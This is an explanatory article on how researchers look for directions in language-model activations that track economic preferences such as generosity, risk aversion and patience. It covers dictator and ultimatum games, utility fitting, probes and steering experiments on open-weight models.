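# How language models represent economic and social preferences internally: directions for generosity, risk and patience

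## What is an economic preference, and how could it be a direction inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. People use these models as agents that make decisions for them, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for human subjects. In both uses, a model may make economic choices, such as how much of a sum to give a stranger, whether to take a gamble, or whether to wait a year for a larger payment. An economic preference is a regular pattern in choices about sharing, risk or delay that a utility function can summarise. A utility function assigns each outcome a score, and the chooser picks the outcome with the highest score. Calling such a pattern a preference does not imply that the model feels or wants anything.

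Researchers have started to look for such patterns inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single direction in the space of those numbers may track how generous, risk-taking or patient the model's next choice will be, and adding more of that direction to the activations may change the choice. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models that are small by current standards and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and inspect their internals. Understanding this evidence requires some experimental economics and a little linear algebra.

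### Measuring preferences by choices

Economic theory models preferences over a few attributes of an outcome. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) lists these as timing, risk and the payoffs of other people. The standard way to measure preferences over other people's payoffs is with small games involving money.

The dictator game is the simplest experiment on social preferences. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of such experiments, reports that dictators typically give about 20% on average.

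In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the minimum. In practice, responders reject many low offers and end up with roughly 40% of the money. Rejections are informative because the responder gives up money to make them. Offers are harder to interpret, since a proposer who offers 40% may be fair-minded or may just be afraid of rejection.

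In the trust game, an investor can send part of an endowment to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. Bartoš and Levely (2023), in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*, cite a meta-analysis in which investors sent half their endowment and trustees returned about 37% of what they received. With tripling, investors got back about 1.1 units for each unit they sent, so they gained very little by trusting.

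The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players can each put money into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each unit contributed becomes two, so every player gets half a unit back. The contributor loses half a unit, and the group as a whole gains one. Selfish players contribute nothing, but most real groups start with contributions well above zero and then give less over repeated rounds. Bartoš and Levely attribute the decline to people who cooperate as long as others do but aim to give slightly less than the group's average.

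None of these games isolates one motive. A dictator may give out of altruism, dislike of inequality or a wish to follow a norm, and an investor's transfer also depends on attitudes to risk. People also contribute more to a public good when the instructions describe the game as a social event rather than an investment. Wording is a bigger concern for a language model than for a person in a laboratory, because the model receives nothing else.

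### Two numbers for fairness

A utility function can compress a person's choices across several of these games into a couple of numbers. The most widely used one for fairness comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players, i and j, with payoffs x_i and x_j, it is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The player values their own money, but loses α in utility for each unit they are behind and β for each unit they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, and that it is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead.

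Now give a dictator 100 units and let s be the amount passed on. As long as s is at most 50, the dictator has 100 − s, the recipient has s, and the dictator is ahead by 100 − 2s. Utility is then

U = (100 − s) − β(100 − 2s) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Giving away one unit takes one unit from the dictator and narrows the gap by two, which is worth 2β, so the dictator's utility changes by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, each unit given lowers utility, and the dictator keeps everything. If β is above 0.5, each unit given raises utility until the split is equal. The dictator stops there because giving more would leave them poorer and behind the other player. If β is exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent among all splits from giving nothing to giving half.

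Fehr and Schmidt point out that this prediction is too extreme. In one experiment they cite, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half, and the other 60% gave something in between, which the formula predicts almost nobody would do. They fix this by letting the discomfort of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap, which makes the function more complicated.

In the ultimatum game, the parameter α determines the smallest share a responder will accept. A responder offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, so they accept only if s is at least α/(1 + 2α). If α = 1, the smallest acceptable share is a third of the money.

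Estimates for people vary by task. Fehr and Charness report averages of about 0.53 for α and 0.33 for β from a meta-analysis of 41 articles. Dictator experiments alone give about 0.27 and 0.39. Their formula puts a weight on the other player's payoff, so their α has the opposite sign, and comparing papers requires checking which convention each one uses. An average β of 0.39 would imply that the average dictator gives nothing, yet dictators give 20%, because the average combines quite different people. The same caution applies when researchers fit α and β to a language model's answers.

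### Risk and delay

Risk preference is usually measured with a series of choices between a lottery and a sure payment. Falk and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries, and their online appendix gives the question they used. It offers a choice between a 50% chance of some amount, and otherwise nothing, and a smaller amount for certain. Five such questions, each depending on the previous answer, narrow down the point at which the person switches from one option to the other.

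That switching point is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser finds as good as the lottery. A coin flip for 100 has an expected value of 50. Someone who would accept a sure 40 in its place, but no less, has a certainty equivalent of 40 and is risk-averse. For a utility function u, the certainty equivalent CE solves u(CE) = 0.5·u(100) + 0.5·u(0). If u is the square root, the right-hand side is 5 and CE is 25.

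The task for patience has the same structure. Falk and colleagues first offered a choice between 100 euros today and 154 euros in 12 months. They then offered 185 euros for waiting to people who had taken the money today, and 125 euros to people who had chosen to wait. Less patient people have a higher annual discount rate. Someone indifferent between 100 euros today and 125 in a year has a rate of 25%, and so values a euro next year at 80 cents today.

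Such money choices directly measure a required rate of return, which Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Measuring Time Preferences* is only partly driven by time preference. To infer a discount rate on well-being itself from that rate of return, an economist has to assume a model of how people use money.

People's preferences are also correlated with each other. Falk and colleagues found that, across countries, patience goes with willingness to take risks, while altruism, trust and returning favours form a separate group. Whether preferences are grouped similarly inside a language model has to be tested, and there's no strong reason to expect that they are.

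### Where a preference could sit in a model

*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to introduce these methods to sociologists before applying them to a dictator game. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes the vectors through 32 layers. It then converts the vector at the last position into scores for 128,256 possible next tokens. If the prompt ends just before the amount to give, those scores determine how much the model gives.

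Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Neither one overwrites the vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it, leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer performs two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

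The running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so information that an early layer adds, such as the fact that the recipient is poor, can stay available to all later layers.

A direction is a vector in this space of 4,096 dimensions. The projection of an activation h on a direction d of length 1 is their dot product h·d, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. "Generosity is a direction" means that, for some d, this projection rises steadily as generosity becomes more present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the general idea in this way. A subspace is the set of activations spanned by a few directions, as two arrows from the same point span a plane.

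### Why expect a straight line?

The idea that language models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". In 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which steers a model by adding a vector to its activations, and Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader programme of reading and controlling concepts through such vectors.

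Part of the reason is that the residual stream is a sum and the blocks read it through matrix multiplication, so they can easily write and read a property that lies along a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) also describes mathematical results in which the ordinary training objective favours linear structure, but those results cover only the last layer. Experiments tend to find the cleanest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has a full explanation for that.

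The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues want each claim limited to one model, one location, one feature and one set of data. A preference such as generosity is at least a good candidate for a direction, because it runs from less to more instead of repeating in a cycle.

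The result of a probe can depend on which feature researchers choose to look for. Researchers trained a small network on move sequences from the board game Othello, then used linear probes to read the board from its activations. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. Similarly, a researcher who looks for "fairness" in a language model and finds nothing may have chosen the wrong quantity. The model might instead represent the recipient's share, or who is ahead.

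Another complication is superposition, in which a model represents many more features than it has dimensions by storing them along directions that overlap slightly. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting prompts can therefore pick up other factors that happen to accompany the intended one. For example, generous prompts may also be warmer, more polite or longer.

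### Finding a direction and intervening on it

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Run the model on many generous prompts and many selfish ones, record the activation h at the same layer and position each time, and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h over generous prompts) − mean(h over selfish prompts)

A linear probe learns from labelled examples instead. It predicts a quantity y, such as the amount given, as

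ŷ = w·h + b

where a fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the errors small. For a yes-or-no label, a further function squeezes the output into a probability. The weight vector w is itself a direction, though it need not match v, because the probe exploits whatever combination of numbers predicts the label best.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

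h' = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength and has nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's α; the two fields just happen to share a letter. Negative values push the opposite way. Removal deletes the component along the direction. With d = v/|v|, the same arrow scaled to length 1,

h' = h − (h·d)d

Some experimenters replace the component with its value from a contrasting input. The numerical example below shows why this is often the better choice.

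Activation patching uses recorded activations and doesn't require a direction. An experimenter runs the model on a selfish prompt and on a generous one, copies the activation at a chosen layer and position from the generous run into the selfish run, and lets the computation continue. If the amount given rises, that location carried information that matters to the choice. Repeating this at every layer and position produces a map of where the model carries such information. Zhang and colleagues regard this family of methods as the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but warn that it takes a lot of compute because each replacement needs its own run.

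A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions without labelled examples. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Training rewards it for reconstructing the activation accurately and penalises it for using many features. An SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so one for Llama-3.1-8B would have between about 65,000 and 524,000. A researcher can search these for a feature that is active when the model shares. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than plain linear methods.

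### A worked example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose activations have two dimensions instead of thousands, and the average activation is (5, 6) over generous prompts and (2, 2) over selfish ones.

The difference of means is v = (5 − 2, 6 − 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is d = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto d is 0.6·5 + 0.8·6 = 7.8 for the generous average and 0.6·2 + 0.8·2 = 2.8 for the selfish average.

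A new prompt produces the activation h = (4, 1). Its projection is 0.6·4 + 0.8·1 = 3.2, much closer to the selfish average, so a researcher would predict a small gift.

Steering with α = 0.5 gives h' = (4 + 1.5, 1 + 2) = (5.5, 3), whose projection is 5.7, a little over halfway between the two averages. With α = 1, the result is (7, 5) and the projection is 8.2, which is past the generous average. A much larger α moves the activation outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs, and the model may then behave in ways that no real prompt would cause.

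Removal subtracts 3.2·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56) from h and leaves (2.08, −1.56). This makes the projection zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to d unchanged. Zero is below even the selfish average of 2.8, so "removing generosity" might make the model look more selfish than any selfish prompt does, rather than neutral. Replacing the component with the generous average avoids this problem, because h + (7.8 − 3.2)d = (6.76, 4.68) has a projection of 7.8.

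The example also shows how a direction can include a second trait by mistake. Suppose the first number had tracked politeness and only the second had tracked giving. The arithmetic would be the same, but every push toward generosity would also shift politeness, by three units for every four units of giving.

### Readable, steerable, used

A claim to have found a generosity direction in a model could mean that the direction can be read, that it can be used to change the model's choices, or that the model normally uses it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

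A direction can be read if projections onto it predict choices on prompts that were not used to build it. This is the easiest claim to establish and the weakest. A probe might succeed just because some prompts contain the word "generous". Lee and colleagues stress that probing alone cannot show that the model uses the information when it produces its answer.

To show that a direction can change choices, an experimenter has to steer along it and see the amount given change, preferably in proportion to α and by more than it would with a random vector of the same length. This is causal evidence about the effect of steering. It is weaker evidence about how the model chooses without steering, because adding the direction could change the amount given even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide.

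The claim that the model normally uses the direction is about ordinary prompts, where nobody intervenes. If it is true, a prompt that makes the model more generous does so at least partly by raising the projection, so holding the projection fixed should block some of the effect. Removal and patching come closer to testing this than steering does, provided the values stay within the natural range. Lee and colleagues classify successful interventions of all these kinds as "representation use". For preferences, it is worth distinguishing whether an intervention works from whether the model normally uses the direction, because strong steering can change behavior through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate.

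The evidence for each of these claims also covers only the setting tested, such as dictator-game prompts at one layer of one model. A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations. To call a direction a disposition, a researcher would have to show transfer, meaning that the same direction, unchanged, also affects the model's behavior on tasks other than the one it came from.

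## Do language models have preferences stable enough to look for inside?

A direction for risk aversion is meaningful only if the model's choices between gambles follow a pattern. If a model takes a lottery when it is option A but refuses the same lottery when it is option B, there is no attitude to risk for a direction to represent, and a probe trained on those choices will find a direction for the letter A. Researchers have found a lot of order in models' choices, but also that those choices shift with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter.

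### Output scores as utilities

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between two investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. Each model had to answer with a single token, A or B.

The score that a model gives each possible next token is its logit. The model produces token i with probability

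P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

where u_i is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model people's choices. In their version, a person picks the option with the highest utility, but each utility includes a random shock, and for one particular distribution of shocks the formula follows exactly. With people, economists have to infer the utilities from the choices. With an open-weight model, Buchanan and Foster simply read off the logits. For closed models, they estimate the same quantities from repeated answers.

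This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any next token, including the answer to a trivia question. Whether the logits behave like the utilities of portfolios is a separate question, and answering it requires a utility function. Buchanan and Foster use a quadratic one. An investor who gets utility x − βx² from a return of x has an expected utility of

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, because the average of x² is σ² + μ². A positive β means risk aversion, and zero means caring only about expected return. (This β has nothing to do with Fehr and Schmidt's.) The formula assumes that μ and σ are all that matters about a portfolio and that one number sets the trade-off between them. It also has a well-known oddity, which is that utility falls once the return exceeds 1/(2β). At the highest β in the study, 0.0114, an investor would rather earn 44%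 than 60%.

For example, suppose portfolio A returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The penalised quantity σ² + μ² is 125 for A and 1,044 for B. B's return is 7 points higher and its penalised quantity is 919 higher, so the investor picks B if β is below 7/919, or about 0.0076.

To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster regress the gap between the two logits on the difference in μ and the difference in σ² + μ². β is the negative of the ratio of the two coefficients. They show the model each pair of portfolios in both orders to cancel any constant bonus it gives the first option.

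Every model was risk averse. Estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, so in the example above Qwen would pick B and Ministral would pick A. The seven open-weight models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the closed ones included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. All of them answered without reasoning first. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89 to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps, partly because Buchanan and Foster chose menus that would be informative. On randomly drawn menus, the estimates of β hardly changed, but the formula explained only 48 to 71% of the variation.

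### Coherent about money, sensitive to presentation

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the choices obey standard axioms of rational choice. The models did very well on anything with economic content. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it every time. Rankings from separate pairs rarely formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. When the researchers gradually changed one portfolio from bad to good, the models' preference switched to it, as it should.

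The models' choices depended on features that carry no economic information. When A and B were the same portfolio, several models put nearly all the probability on one label instead of half on each. Adding a third portfolio worse than both should leave the odds between the original two unchanged. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 on a single comparison means that adding the worse portfolio shifted the odds by a factor of about 15.

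Position mattered most when the options were close. Across the open-weight models, it determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good. These results are reassuring about the models' rankings in general, but less so for studying risk attitudes, because only the trade-offs reveal them.

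Changing the wording did more damage. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with a compact list in place of full sentences, and with a version that swapped in neutral synonyms. These are the resulting values of β:

| Model | Standard wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
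| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Changing the layout barely affects Gemma 4, but it moves Llama 3.1 8B, the model Ma used for the dictator game, from the second most risk averse of the seven to almost risk neutral. Asking Llama to reason before answering also cut its β from 0.0091 to 0.0050 and increased its position bias. So the sign of β, which indicates risk aversion in every model, is fairly robust in this task, but its size depends partly on the prompt.

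### Recovering a known answer

The method behind such an estimate might return a plausible number whatever the model was doing. Buchanan and Foster checked this by building models with a known risk aversion. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained its weights further) so that its logit gap on each menu would match the gap implied by a chosen β. The target β was 0.0001, close to risk neutral, for one version and 0.0045 for the other. Extra training terms penalised favouring a label or reacting to a useless third option.

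On menus that the models had not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Each differs from its target by more than three standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, not inside them as the paper states. The differences are still tiny in economic terms. Both models also became almost indifferent to labels.

The check shows that the method measures β correctly when a model has one, and that an 8-billion-parameter model need not be sensitive to position. It can't show that an ordinary model has a β, because the fine-tuned models were trained to fit the quadratic formula.

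### Utilities for everything

Portfolios are a narrow domain. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single utility function could describe a model's choices among almost any outcomes. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, sampling several answers in each order. The study covered 23 models. The strongest, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were current in early 2025 but are now far behind the best models.

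Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome a utility drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean m and variance s². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. A fitting procedure chooses the means and variances that best match the observed choices. The test is whether they also predict choices that the procedure didn't use.

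The predictions improved steadily with scale. Cycles became rarer, occurring in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a smooth discount curve, although the analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

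*Utility Engineering* also tests whether a model's utilities can be read from its activations. The researchers fed each model the text of one outcome, recorded its activations, and trained a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted freely to each outcome, which is evidence that the activations contain this information. But most people would agree on whether an asteroid strike is worse than a kayak, and the probe may be reading a general representation of good and bad events, which a language model needs just to predict text. The researchers didn't steer along the probe's direction to see whether choices changed.

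Mazeika and colleagues did try to change the utilities by retraining, which they call "utility control". They simulated a citizens' assembly, with Llama 3.3 70B playing six citizens per question from census profiles, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's votes. Agreement with the majority on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as reshaping the underlying preferences and not just behaviour, but the training signal was the probability of answering A or B, and they report no test of whether the probed utilities also changed.

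### The case that the prompt creates the preference

The most quoted result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result arose because the model was forced to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives across the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose the midpoint in 100% of comparisons.

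Their other experiments were on cultural attitudes. On 180 survey questions, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between real countries' answers. When models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking for a reason first also changed the ratings, by a lot on some dimensions. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked.

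The neutrality result also holds for models other than GPT-4o. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so 48% to 100% of the time.

In reply to the concern about option order, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference, forced to pick a letter, picks the same letter every time. If so, averaging over both orders should turn those answers into 50–50 splits and make the fitted utilities predict better, and it does. Buchanan and Foster found that position determines the choice when portfolios are about equally good. That fits this account, but it fits equally well with a simple position bias that shows up whenever nothing stronger opposes it. Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, relabelled the options and buried the questions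 in software logs, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

None of this fully answers the point about neutrality. When a model leans consistently one way under forced choice, something in the model must produce that lean. But it may be a weak tie-breaker that has no effect once the model can decline to choose, so some readers went too far in calling it a deeply held value. The problem is less serious for choices about money than for choices about whose life counts for more, because developers have strong reasons to train models to treat lives equally and little reason to train them to be indifferent between portfolios.

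### Newer models are steadier, partly because they calculate

More recent tests suggest that much of the instability is a feature of weaker models. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens of game currency against a sure amount between 5 and 15. They varied the response format and option order, and for four frontier models they also tried 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that shouldn't affect the choice. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the certainty equivalent moved by less than 0.2 tokens under any kind of variation, and usually by nothing. Claude Opus 5 moved by up to 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the figures are spreads, so a larger number means less stable.)

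Across generations of OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as risk neutral because the switch falls between a sure 9 and a sure 10. This doesn't really conflict with Buchanan and Foster, who tested mostly older or smaller models and allowed no reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the rise to newer models working out each option's expected value and choosing the larger one. That makes the models very consistent but leaves less of a risk attitude to look for.

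There is some evidence that models' risk attitudes are consistent across tasks that don't reduce to arithmetic. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone, triage patients and invest money. In each task the model first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act, which separates perceiving a risk from accepting it. Five of the six ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The shared order of the five is suggestive, but excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the pattern look more consistent than it is.

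Stable choices may also have little influence on anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, which confirms the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after urging the model to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

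### The stability a direction needs

Researchers can search for a risk direction even if a model's risk aversion varies, as long as its choices respond to relevant content in an orderly way. This is because a difference of means compares the same model under two kinds of prompt. Models' choices mostly do respond in an orderly way. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that cautious prompts made every model tested more risk averse and aggressive prompts made every model more risk-taking. The prompts are an obvious reason for these changes in preference, and researchers can use the contrast between them to build a direction.

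The experimenter has to balance everything else that affects the choice. If the safe portfolio always comes first, as option A, the difference between "safe" and "risky" activations will include the difference between choosing A and choosing B. Swapping the options, varying the labels and using several wordings removes much of this, and leaving out near-ties removes choices that position alone decides.

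A direction should be called the model's risk attitude only if it also works under wordings that weren't used to build it. This is a demanding test for the small open-weight models used in most of this research. The models with the steadiest preferences are closed, so outsiders can't inspect their activations. Llama 3.1 8B's measured risk aversion nearly vanishes when the prompt uses a list instead of sentences. A direction built from the sentences should at least have to predict the model's choices from the list.

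## Can one direction make a model more generous or more selfish?

The dictator game is a good test of a direction because the whole decision is one number, the share of the money that the model gives away. Two studies from 2026 steered small open-weight models and measured that share. Both found that steering could make a model more generous, but their results differed when steering toward selfishness.

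### What models give without steering

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models. Eight have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The other two, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, have about 109 and 400 billion and were used in only some of the experiments.

In their dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot and B, unusually, can reject it. If B rejects it, A keeps the whole pot, so a selfish A has no reason to offer anything. As a check, the researchers also ran a "pie game", in which A cuts the pot into two parts and B picks one. Even a selfish A should then cut it in half, and the eight smaller models did roughly that.

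They worded the dictator game in three ways. In one, the model and the user divide the pot between them. In another, the model plays Player A against a Player B. In the last, it only advises Player A. These are the average offers, in percent of the pot, that their regressions imply when the model doesn't have to explain itself:

| Model | Dividing with the user | Playing Player A | Advising Player A |
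|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Phi 4 14B | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 16 | 44 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Player A in the dictator game, eight of the ten models give close to half the pot, well above the human average. The size of the pot makes no real difference. Gemma 3 gives nothing, however the game is worded, and Maverick gives little.

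Cook and colleagues attribute the low offers in the last column to the model's role as an adviser. But only the advice prompt includes a reminder that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, so the models whose offers dropped to near zero may just have followed that instruction. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 still recommended offering about half, which is bad advice given that objective and suggests that their equal splits aren't entirely about fairness.

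The models' explanations also suggest that they were recalling the literature on the more famous ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". This is true of the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is rejected, but it is irrelevant here. Gemma 3 made the same mistake in justifying a low offer, expecting the other player to take something rather than nothing.

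### How averse to inequality are they?

Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to the offers. For an offered share p, they write the value to Player A as

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here α measures the dislike of being ahead and β the dislike of being behind, the reverse of the usual labels. The probability of each offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), so a larger λ means noisier choices.

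The paper reports the estimates as logarithms, so Mistral v0.3's value of 0.596 for α means e^0.596, or 1.81. Except for Maverick, at 0.17, the converted estimates for the dislike of being ahead range from 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found that people's aversion averaged 0.33 for being ahead and 0.47 for being behind. Cook and colleagues compare their models with an earlier version of this work, but don't swap the labels back. They also give the human figure for being ahead as about 0.49, but the figure in that version is 0.29. Correcting both errors makes the models look even more averse to being ahead, relative to people.

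The exact size of these estimates means very little, though. Below an equal split, v(p) is a straight line with slope 2α − 1, and above it the slope is −(1 + 2β). The probabilities depend only on those two slopes divided by λ, so the offers can't determine α, β and λ separately. For Mistral v0.3, the published values of α = 1.81, β = 1.66 and λ = 0.34 predict the same offers as α = 0.89, β = 0.14 and λ = 0.10. Only the first set implies that the model would throw away its own money to reduce its lead over the other player.

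The offers do show whether α is above 0.5, the point where giving becomes worthwhile. If β can't be negative, the point estimates imply an α of at least about 0.7 for every fitted model except Maverick. That is twice the human average, so most of these models still choose as if they dislike being ahead more than people do.

### Currency trades and personas

Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game to get the models away from the textbook version. In one disguise, a forex trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, so any discount is money given away.

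Offers generally moved towards zero as the story became more anonymous and technical. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions, even though Scout had been giving almost half. But the effect depends on the model and the story. When a traveller home from Japan could sell leftover yen to an acquaintance, Phi 4 still suggested a discount of about half. In two versions about a landlord reducing a tenant's rent, it suggested 16% and 6%.

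I don't think the result shows that the models' fairness was only superficial, because the disguise changes what the act means. A trader who gives an institution an unnecessary discount is making a mistake, and many generous people would refuse to do it.

Personas had much less effect. The researchers took 60 fictional people from a dataset built to resemble the US population and told each model to answer as one of them, collecting about 25,000 responses per model. The choice of persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, and at most 6% in any other model's. Gemma 3 also began to give something once it had a persona. The other models mostly kept the same offer but changed how they justified it. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 played "Kathleen", an accountant, it offered 45% and justified the offer in terms of professional values.

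### A direction from "rational" to "fair"

Cook and colleagues then built a direction, which they call a control vector, from pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. In a typical pair, one system prompt describes the model as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent", and both continue with the forex story. The difference between the activations for the two prompts gives a vector at each layer, and they added a multiple of it at every layer while the model ran. Positive multiples push the model towards rational optimizing and negative ones towards fairness.

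They sampled about 100 responses at each steering strength from Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The shifts were slight in the forex story, which they attribute to the story's strong pull towards zero. They were considerable in the ordinary dictator game, where positive steering moved offers towards zero and negative steering moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers, but only at extreme strengths.

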